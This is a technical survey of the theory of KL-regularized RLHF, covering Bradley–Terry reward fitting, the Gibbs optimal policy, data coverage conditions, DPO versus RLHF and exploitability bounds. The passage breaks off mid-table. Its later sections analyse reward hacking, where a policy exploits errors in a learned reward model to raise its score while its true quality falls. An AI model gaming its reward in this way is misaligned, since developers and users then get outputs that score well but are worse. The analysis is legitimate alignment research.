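# Theoretical guarantees for KL-regularized RLHF with imperfect reward models and limited preference data

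## Learning a reward from comparisons and optimizing it under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, and it gives each response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, and needed only 5,000 comparisons for some tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out what became the standard pipeline: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, reward fitting, and finally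 reinforcement learning.

A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons is wrong about some responses, and a policy trained only to maximize its score may learn to produce those responses. Developers therefore penalize the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model they started with. Theorists try to prove how many comparisons this method needs to get close to the best policy, which responses the comparisons must include, and how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors.

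### Comparisons as evidence about a reward

Most of this theory treats the prompt as a context x and the whole response as a single action y. A language model is then a policy π that gives each response a probability π(y | x). Since every episode ends after one response, the problem is a contextual bandit, the one-step case of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was trained this way. In each episode, the model responded to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. The simplification leaves out conversations and longer tasks in which one response affects the next prompt.

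The link between rewards and human choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, so two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a labeler perceives each reward with independent Gumbel noise and picks the response that seems better. The noise is considerable in practice. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6 if all pairs had the same difference and the labelers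 chose independently.

Developers estimate the reward by maximum likelihood. Given n comparisons in which labelers preferred yᵢ⁺ to yᵢ⁻, the learned reward r̂ is the function that maximizes

Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

If B beats A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Theorists often simplify it to a linear function of fixed features, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the fit then becomes a logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, those vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

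The likelihood depends only on reward differences, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding the same amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this shift also leaves the optimal KL-regularized policy unchanged.

With few comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward may also be infinite. If a response has won its only comparison, and nothing ties its reward to those of other responses, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated reward goes to infinity. Theorists rule this out by bounding the size of θ or of the rewards. Most of them also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class of functions that the reward model can represent. Typical theorems also assume that the n comparisons are independent,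 but InstructGPT's labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 closely correlated comparisons. The number of comparisons in a preference dataset can therefore be larger than the n that should be used in a bound.

### The penalized objective and its solution

Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, the divergence of a policy from it is

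KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that only ever gives responses from a set to which π_ref assigns probability p has a divergence of at least log(1/p). The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with an average over prompts in both terms and with y drawn from π. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference policy. Notation varies a good deal in this literature. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write η for β, while Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, write η for 1/β.

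The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and define Z = Σ_y π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Then define the policy

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

This is a valid probability distribution, because its terms are nonnegative and dividing by Z makes them sum to one. Solving the definition for the reward gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives

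J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_r. So the Gibbs policy π_r is the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_r.

Moving from the reference policy to the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. The Gibbs policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who normalized the reward to unit variance under the reference policy, used 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarization tasks. For InstructGPT, human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. At β = 0.02, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e^50,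 or about 5 × 10²¹. The policy need not become deterministic, because a language model may assign any particular long response a probability far smaller than e^(−50), and many responses may have similar rewards.

Choosing β amounts to choosing a KL budget K, an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose that the Gibbs policy for some β has divergence K. No other policy with divergence at most K can have a higher expected reward, because it would then also do better on the penalized objective, which the Gibbs policy maximizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the problem directly as maximizing the learned reward subject to a divergence of at most K. They call such a budget the consensus recipe against overoptimization, the regime in which a higher learned reward means a lower true one. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the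 same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target, 6 nats for one style task and 10 for another. These limits are loose, since a policy with a budget of 10 nats can confine itself to responses that the reference policy would produce once in 22,000 samples.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Developers therefore approximate the Gibbs policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), while theorists usually assume an oracle that returns it exactly. This difference can matter. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the estimated optimum after 2 million episodes, although longer training largely closed it.

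### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. A is an adequate answer, B is a better one, and C is a confident but false answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Their reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. If developers draw 100 pairs from the reference policy, only about four, on average, will compare C with another response, so a few odd labels can badly distort the estimate of C's reward. Suppose the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, which are correct for A and B but wrong for C.

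| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 5 | 0.550 | 0.425 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.737 | 0.105 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.05 | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.90 | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Full best response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

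At β = 5 the policy hardly changes. At β = 0.5 it mostly gives B. The probability of C has grown fivefold, a larger factor than B's, but it started so low that the policy's true reward still increases. At β = 0.05 the policy gives C almost every time and is nearly a full best response, the policy that maximizes the learned reward with no penalty.

### Suboptimality and sample complexity

The suboptimality gap is the amount by which a policy falls short of a comparison policy under the true reward. Researchers compute it in two ways. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, leave out the KL term. For a learned policy π̂ their gap is

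E[r*(x, π*(x))] − E[r*(x, π̂(x))],

where π* always picks the response with the highest true reward and π̂ always picks the one with the highest learned reward. Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues keep the KL term. Their gap is J(π*) − J(π̂), with the true reward inside J. In the analysis of Zhao and colleagues, π* is the Gibbs policy for the true reward, while Xiong and colleagues allow other comparison policies as well.

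The two gaps can differ widely for the same policy. In the example, the policy at β = 0.5 has a gap of 0.37 without the KL term, since always giving B would earn 1. With the KL term, the gap is 0.21. A perfect reward model would bring the gap with the KL term to zero, but the gap without it would still be 0.18, because the penalty keeps some probability on A. A small gap with the KL term therefore means that the policy is close to the best one available at that β, but its responses may still be far from the best possible.

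Sample complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs to bring the gap below ε with high probability, say 1 − δ. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the sample complexity grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. A sample complexity figure is ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two gaps it refers to.

### Exploitability

A suboptimality gap mixes the harm from a wrong reward with the gain from optimizing whatever part of it is right. To isolate the errors, one can compare a policy's gain in learned reward with its gain in true reward, both relative to the reference policy:

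excess(π) = (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) − (E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*]).

Measuring gains from the reference policy cancels the arbitrary shift f(x), which would otherwise make the difference between r̂ and r* meaningless. Exploitability is the largest excess that a policy can reach, and it comes in two versions:

- unrestricted exploitability, the maximum of excess(π) over all policies;
- exploitability at budget K, the maximum over policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K.

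The unrestricted maximum is the usual worst case because it holds for any optimizer, including one that reaches the full best response, the policy Zhu and colleagues analyze. The maximum at a given divergence budget is closer to how developers train models, since a penalty or cap on the divergence limits how much probability can move to responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

In the example, the reward model's only error is to overrate C by 2.5. Unrestricted exploitability is 2.45, which the full best response attains. With a divergence budget of 0.45 nats, a policy could raise the probability of C to about 0.26, for an excess of 0.59. The Gibbs policy with the same divergence has an excess of only 0.21, because most of its divergence comes from raising the probability of B, whose learned reward is correct. Exploitability under a divergence budget is therefore still an upper limit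 on a trained policy's excess. How close the policy comes to that limit depends on whether the responses that the reward model overrates are also the ones it scores highest.

### Offline and online comparisons

With offline data, developers collect a fixed set of comparisons before they optimize the policy, typically on responses from the reference policy or other existing models. With online data, labelers also compare responses from the policy during training, and developers refit the reward model as new labels arrive. The distinction is about human labels, because PPO samples fresh responses from the current policy in both cases. With offline data, only a fixed reward model scores those responses.

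The choice affects which errors the data can correct. In the three-response example, the policy at β = 0.5 gives C about 10% of the time, so 100 new pairs from that policy would include about 19 that compare C with another response, compared with four from the reference policy. The general condition is coverage, or how well the responses in the data represent those a given policy produces.

Ziegler and colleagues tried both offline and online collection. Online collection was important for summarization but made no clear difference for continuing text in a given style, which needed little data. It also complicated the software and made it hard to catch careless labelers in time. As a middle ground, they recommended collecting data in batches, where developers optimize the policy against a frozen reward model, collect comparisons on its responses, refit the reward model, and repeat. According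 to Xiong and colleagues, later developers have typically run this cycle about once a week. They call the setting hybrid when it begins with offline data. Meta's developers did this for LLaMA 2, starting with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and keeping them in the training mixture throughout.

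## How data coverage limits what the learned reward can be trusted on

A reward model's average error depends on which responses are included in the average. In the three-response example, the learned reward is wrong only about C. Its root-mean-square error is 0.35 on responses from the reference policy, 0.81 on those from the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5, and 2.5 at β = 0.05. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the reference policy would hardly reveal this error, because C rarely appears in them.

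Proofs about RLHF therefore need a bound on the learned reward's error over the data and a factor for how much that error can grow on another policy's responses. Coverage conditions limit this factor.

### The error on the compared pairs

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the data error for linear rewards, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. Let uᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i. The data covariance matrix is

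Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here θ* is the true parameter vector, n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, δ is the probability with which the bound may fail, and C is a universal constant. The factor γ reflects how little a single comparison may reveal. The norm on the left is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), and multiplying it out gives

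√((1/n) Σᵢ (⟨θ̂, uᵢ⟩ − ⟨θ*, uᵢ⟩)²),

which is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences over the pairs that people compared. When the data leave some direction of θ undetermined, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ_D and a term λB² under the root, where B is an upper limit on the length of θ.

For a new pair of responses with feature difference u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

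|⟨θ̂ − θ*, u⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D} · √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u).

The last factor is large when the compared responses rarely differed along the direction of u. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind shrinks the first factor but does not change the last.

### The exponential factor γ

The factor γ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have at any allowed reward difference. If all rewards lie in an interval of width R_max,

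γ = 1 / (2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max)).

(The lemma for pairs has half this range in the exponent. But two rewards between −LB and LB, where L limits the length of the feature vectors, can differ by 2LB, and 2LB is the exponent in the same paper's theorem on rankings split into pairs.)

γ is 0.105 for R_max = 2 and 0.000045 for R_max = 10. Since the bound contains γ²n, raising R_max from 2 to 10 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 5 million. With 4,096 features, and with C set to 1 for illustration, reaching a root-mean-square error of 0.1 requires about 37 million comparisons at R_max = 2 and 2 × 10¹⁴ at R_max = 10.

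Lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of the reward gap. A response that is better by 5 loses one comparison in 149, and one that is better by 6 loses one in 404. Telling these cases apart takes hundreds of labels, whereas a few dozen are enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. Zhao and colleagues have a similar exponential factor in their bounds and call it common in the RLHF literature.

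*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, R_max, for online data. Several online methods compare the current policy's response with one from the reference policy. The current policy's response then wins nearly every time, whether or not a much better one exists. The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, instead trains a policy to beat the reference policy, makes that policy the next opponent, and repeats this about R_max times. Each stage improves the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount, so the last comparisons are close. The number of comparisons needed to reach a suboptimality gap of ε, measured without the KL term, then grows as d·R_max⁷/ε². At a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, against about 490 million for 1/γ², so the saving is moderate unless rewards spread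 very widely. The proof assumes realizability, a β that shrinks during training, and, in its main version, preference probabilities that are linear in known features.

An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fits the explanation, but only weakly. After three rounds of training, the policy beat the initial model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each training pair came from the current policy, and 89.4% of the time when one came from the initial model. When one came from the initial model, the distribution of rewards also barely changed between the second and third rounds.

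Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, treat any realizable class of rewards. Their algorithm pairs the response with the highest estimated reward with one that might plausibly be better. Once both are nearly optimal, their rewards are close together, and the slope of the sigmoid is near its maximum of 1/4. For linear rewards between −B and B, the two responses' combined shortfall, summed over T comparisons, is at most of order

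d√(BT) + d²B² / σ′(2B)²,

up to logarithms, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The exponential factor survives in the second term, which hardly grows with T. "Lower-order" is a statement about very large T, however. With d = 4,096 and B = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is the larger one until T reaches about 5 × 10²⁶.

Both algorithms choose which pairs people label. With a fixed dataset, lopsided pairs can't be replaced with close ones, so γ remains in the bound. A finer analysis can sometimes use the slope at the true parameters instead of the worst slope over all allowed parameters, as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does in another online setting. This helps when the true reward differences are moderate.

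### Four notions of coverage

Suppose that the compared responses come from π_ref. All-policy coverage, also called global coverage, requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy π, prompt x and response y. Some policy always gives the rarest response, so C_glo is one over the smallest reference probability. In the example it is 1/0.02 = 50. For a language model it is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible responses of 100 tokens, and at least one of them must have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹.

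Single-policy concentrability is the same ratio for the comparison policy alone. If that policy always gives B, the coefficient is 1/0.38, or 2.6, however rare C is. The algorithm determines which of the two coefficients appears in a guarantee. In the offline-learning bounds of *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a policy that maximizes the learned reward needs coverage of every policy that could be the maximizer, because it may favor any response whose reward is overestimated. Single-policy coverage is enough for a pessimistic algorithm, which lowers its reward estimates for poorly covered responses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the single-policy coefficient cannot be computed exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

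Local coverage limits the ratio for every policy in a ball around π_ref, meaning those whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most K. If the comparison policy is in the ball, this condition lies between these two in strength. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyze RLHF. In the example, K = 0.45 nats gives a coefficient of about 13, because a policy in the ball can make C about 13 times as likely as π_ref does. At K = 0.005 nats, the coefficient is 1.8. At 3.91 nats or more, the ball includes the policy that always gives C, so the coefficient is 50 again.

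These three definitions are based on how often responses occur and don't account for what a reward model can learn about one response from data on another. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) identifies this as a defect of density ratios when rewards come from a structured class. Coverage in feature space corrects it by using the factor √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u) from the confidence bound. Zhu and colleagues apply this factor to a single policy, with u equal to the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed vector v. They need v because comparisons determine only differences in reward. For example, if two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate. The factor for the first response is then unbounded when v = 0, but at most 1 when v is the feature vector of the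 second.

Zhao and colleagues require feature-space coverage of every response. For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference between them at any response, after removing a shift that depends only on the prompt, must be at most D² times the variance of that difference under the reference policy. A well-chosen reference policy can bring D² down to the order of d, however many responses there are. They note that this condition and local coverage do not imply each other.

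If each of the three responses has its own parameter, the feature-space factor depends only on how often the responses are compared with each other. The values below are for pairs drawn from the reference policy.

| Notion of coverage | What it has to cover | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy | Every policy | 50 |
| Local, K = 0.45 nats | Policies within the KL ball | about 13 |
| Local, K = 0.005 nats | Policies within the KL ball | 1.8 |
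| Single-policy | The policy that always gives B | 2.6 |
| Feature space | The reward difference between B and A | 1.5 |
| Feature space | The reward difference between C and A | 5.1 |

The feature-space figures multiply a root-mean-square error, so their squares are more comparable to the density ratios. The feature-space figures are finite only if the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through other responses. With 100 pairs drawn from the reference policy, there is about a 2% chance that C is never compared with A or B, in which case the data provide no information about C's reward.

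Shared features can remove that problem. Suppose the reward model has a single feature with the values 0, 1 and −1 for A, B and C. Comparisons of A with B then determine θ, and with it the reward of C, even if no comparison includes C. But suppose the feature measures something like confidence and has the values 0, 1 and 1.5. The same comparisons then give C a learned reward of 1.5, which is the error in the example. The two cases have the same data covariance and differ only in realizability, since no multiple of the second feature equals the true rewards. Comparisons of A with B cannot test whether realizability holds.

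### Why offline DPO needs global coverage

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gave r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and the term with Z cancels in reward differences. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives an objective in the policy alone,

Σᵢ log σ(β log(π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)) − β log(π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ))).

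Song and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF need different data coverage, although several authors had described them as equivalent because they start from the same KL-penalized objective. Developers train DPO on a fixed dataset, without sampling from the policy. In Song and colleagues' analysis, both methods use offline comparisons, but RLHF also uses unlabeled responses sampled from the policy during training to estimate the KL penalty. These responses are the "online data" in the paper's title.

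One counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which π_ref generates only y₁ and y₂, so the optimal policy never generates y₃. Suppose a policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref) up to the normalizing term, is too low by a small amount s for both y₁ and y₂. This policy is nearly perfect on the data, but its probabilities for y₁ and y₂ are e^(−s/β) times the optimal ones. The remaining probability goes to y₃, and is 9.5% when β = 0.5 and s = 0.05. Since π_ref never generates y₃, the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and the penalized objective is −∞.

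The DPO loss alone allows a worse outcome, because lowering both probabilities by a common factor doesn't change the difference the loss depends on. A policy could therefore produce y₃ 90% of the time and still fit the comparisons perfectly. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when the implicit reward is close to the true reward, which is a stricter condition than getting reward differences right. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimization, a related offline method.

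An actual language model gives every response some positive probability, so its divergence is finite. But the counterexample still shows the weakness of the DPO loss, which contains π_ref only at responses in the dataset and does not penalize moving probability to other responses.

RLHF does penalize it, because developers estimate the divergence on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues assume that every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping or normalizing. The Gibbs policy for r̂ does at least as well on the penalized objective as π_ref, whose penalty is zero. Its divergence, multiplied by β, is therefore at most its gain in learned reward, and that gain is at most 2R′. So

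KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The rest of the proof turns an error on the data into a suboptimality gap with the KL term. Since π̂ is optimal for r̂, the gap is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from π* and a response from π̂. Replacing both policies by π_ref in this average costs a factor equal to the coverage coefficient. If ε is the mean squared reward error on responses from π_ref, the result is

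J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O(C_K·√ε), with K = 2R′/β.

For DPO, the same steps give a bound of O(C_glo·√ε), where ε is now the error of the implicit reward. Global coverage is therefore sufficient for DPO as well as necessary.

The separation depends on bounded rewards. If r̂(y₃) could be arbitrarily large, RLHF would fail on the same example, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The separation is also less useful to developers than it seems at the values of β they use. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.02, the KL ball's radius K is 100 nats, so the ball includes a policy that always gives a response with reference probability e^(−100). In the three-response example at β = 0.5, R′ is 1.5 and K is 6 nats, so local coverage is no better than global coverage. The bound is about 50 × 0.35, or 18, before constants, while the actual gap is 0.21. Developers could replace 2R′/β with a measured divergence,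 which is often much smaller, but the proof also requires the unknown optimal policy to lie within the ball.

A policy with a modest KL divergence from π_ref can still give some response exponentially more often than π_ref does, so Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for standard RLHF. Other algorithms can learn with this coverage, since according to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), single-policy concentrability is necessary and sufficient for learning in offline KL-regularized bandits. Zhu and colleagues give a four-action bandit in which maximizing the learned reward without a KL penalty fails no matter how many comparisons there are.

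The theory suggests a repair for DPO, which is to add a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. Song and colleagues call the result hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It needs no reward model and no further labels. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
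| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did and won more often, though less often than PPO in earlier work. This supports the account of where DPO goes wrong but does not test the coverage bounds, which would be extremely large at a KL divergence of 27 nats if they used the worst-case density ratio.

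### A bound that developers can compute

Most of these coefficients involve the true reward or an optimal policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a different team from the one behind SE-POPO, replace the true parameters by the learned ones. For each comparison they take the gradient gᵢ of the learned reward difference with respect to the parameters. The matrix (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ then plays the part of the data covariance, and its smallest eigenvalue α̂ measures coverage. In the linear case, their theorems combine to bound the gap without the KL term by

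(2b² / (α̂ζ)) · √(8d log(2d/δ) / n),

where b limits the length of the reward's gradient and ζ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, so the exponential factor is still there. For nonlinear rewards the formula is longer, but it also goes to zero as n grows. The earlier nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues levels off at a positive constant.

The theorem assumes realizability, bounded parameters, and a reward that varies smoothly with them. In the nonlinear case, it also requires enough comparisons and a small enough parameter space. The most restrictive condition is that α̂ must be positive, which requires at least as many comparisons as trainable parameters because a sum of n rank-one matrices has rank at most n. This rules out reward models with billions of parameters unless developers train only a small part of them.

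Even for small models, the bound is large unless there is a lot of data. The average squared length of the gradients gᵢ is at most 4b², so α̂ cannot exceed 4b²/d, and ζ cannot exceed 1/4. For a linear reward with 84 parameters and δ = 0.05, the bound therefore stays above 1 until there are about 150 million comparisons.

The theory is more useful as a guide to which comparisons to collect. In a simulated running task, Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward model on 100 comparisons labeled with the task's true reward. It predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised its accuracy to 77.4%, while instead adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%.

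### A bound with a clipped KL penalty

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, instead bound how far a given policy's measured objective, computed with the learned reward on a finite sample, may be from its true objective. Their analysis also accounts for how developers estimate the KL penalty in practice, which most theory omits. Developers average the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses, and they often clip each value to between −τ and τ because a few extreme values can destabilize training.

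With N prompts and m responses to each, the difference is at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ)·(√(log(4/δ)/(2N)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2Nm)));
- reward shift: √(1 + χ²)·√L, where L is the mean squared reward error on the reward model's training distribution and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's responses from that distribution;
- KL clipping: β times the average amount that clipping removes from |ℓ|.

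A lower τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, which more data cannot remove. The best τ clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots in the sampling term. With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, it clips the most extreme 14% of responses. If developers estimate this threshold from the same sample, the theorem no longer strictly applies, and Tang and colleagues call this procedure a heuristic.

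Coverage enters through the reward-shift term. Its coefficient is the root mean square of the density ratio for the policy in question, rather than the largest ratio over a whole class of policies. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the coefficient is 1.42, so the term is 0.50, and the learned reward overstates the policy's true reward by 0.26. At β = 0.05, the term and the overstatement are both 2.5. The coefficient also accounts for a change in prompts, which matters when users ask for things the labelers didn't see.

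The theorem assumes that true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, that χ² and the average of |ℓ| are finite, and that developers fix the policy before drawing the evaluation sample. A second theorem allows them to choose the policy afterwards, but adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates if they pick among saved checkpoints. Neither theorem relates L to the number of human comparisons. Developers also cannot measure L from preference labels, because it compares the learned reward with the true one.

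## Full best response and KL-regularized response to a wrong reward

The usual argument against maximizing a learned reward is that a reward model fitted to finitely many comparisons differs somewhere from the true reward, so some change in the policy raises the learned reward and lowers the true one. An optimizer that finds this change and keeps moving the policy in that direction ends at the full best response. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the harmful change exists, and the full best response does lasting damage in the four-action bandit of Zhu and colleagues. The argument and both results omit the KL penalty and its coefficient β. A penalty leaves the harmful direction in place but limits how far the policy moves in it.

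### Why almost every learned reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the set the same way, and a reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same expected reward. Their main theorem is that any two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable on any set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different probabilities.

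For a single prompt, a policy is a list of response probabilities, and its expected reward is linear in them. Let v be a small transfer of probability between responses, whose entries sum to zero. The transfer changes the learned reward by ⟨r̂, v⟩ and the true reward by ⟨r*, v⟩. Unless r̂ equals a positive multiple of r* plus a constant, some v makes the first change positive and the second negative, and a small enough step along v stays inside an open set of policies. For longer tasks, the proof replaces the probabilities with the expected number of visits to each state and action.

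In RLHF, equivalence therefore requires r̂(x, y) = a·r*(x, y) + f(x), with the same a > 0 for every prompt. No reward model fitted to finite data will meet this condition exactly. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when policies are restricted to those within any ε > 0 of the optimum, or to those that are nearly deterministic. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper, it also holds for policies sufficiently close to a base policy. A KL ball around the reference policy is such a set, however small its radius K.

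For almost any finite set of policies, however, there is a nontrivial reward that is neither equivalent to the true one nor hackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A developer who picks among ten saved checkpoints is choosing from a finite set, but the theorem guarantees only that some such reward exists, and the learned reward may not be one.

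The theorem is about pairs of policies, regardless of which ones an optimizer visits. Suppose that three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best response 45% of the time and the worst 55% of the time has a higher learned reward than one that always gives the middle response (1.35 against 1), but a lower true reward (0.9 against 1). So the rewards are hackable, even though the full best response to the learned reward is also the best policy under the true reward.

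The Gibbs policies are safe in this case as well. As 1/β increases, the Gibbs policy's true reward changes at a rate equal to

Cov(r*, r̂), taken over the responses of the current Gibbs policy.

If two rewards rank the responses in the same order, their covariance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the true reward. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the covariance is 0.20 under the reference policy. As β decreases, the covariance reaches zero at β ≈ 0.48, where the true reward peaks at 0.63. Below β ≈ 0.23, the true reward is lower than under the reference policy. The two rewards in this example are hackable at every β, but lowering β reduces the true reward only once the covariance is negative.

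*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" for this kind of reason. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Part of the problem is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low learned reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and a KL penalty limits optimization.

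### A bandit in which the greedy policy fails

The four-action bandit of Zhu and colleagues includes a dataset and a policy produced by the learned reward, both of which the hackability theorem lacks. It has one prompt, and its reward is linear in three features with true parameters θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
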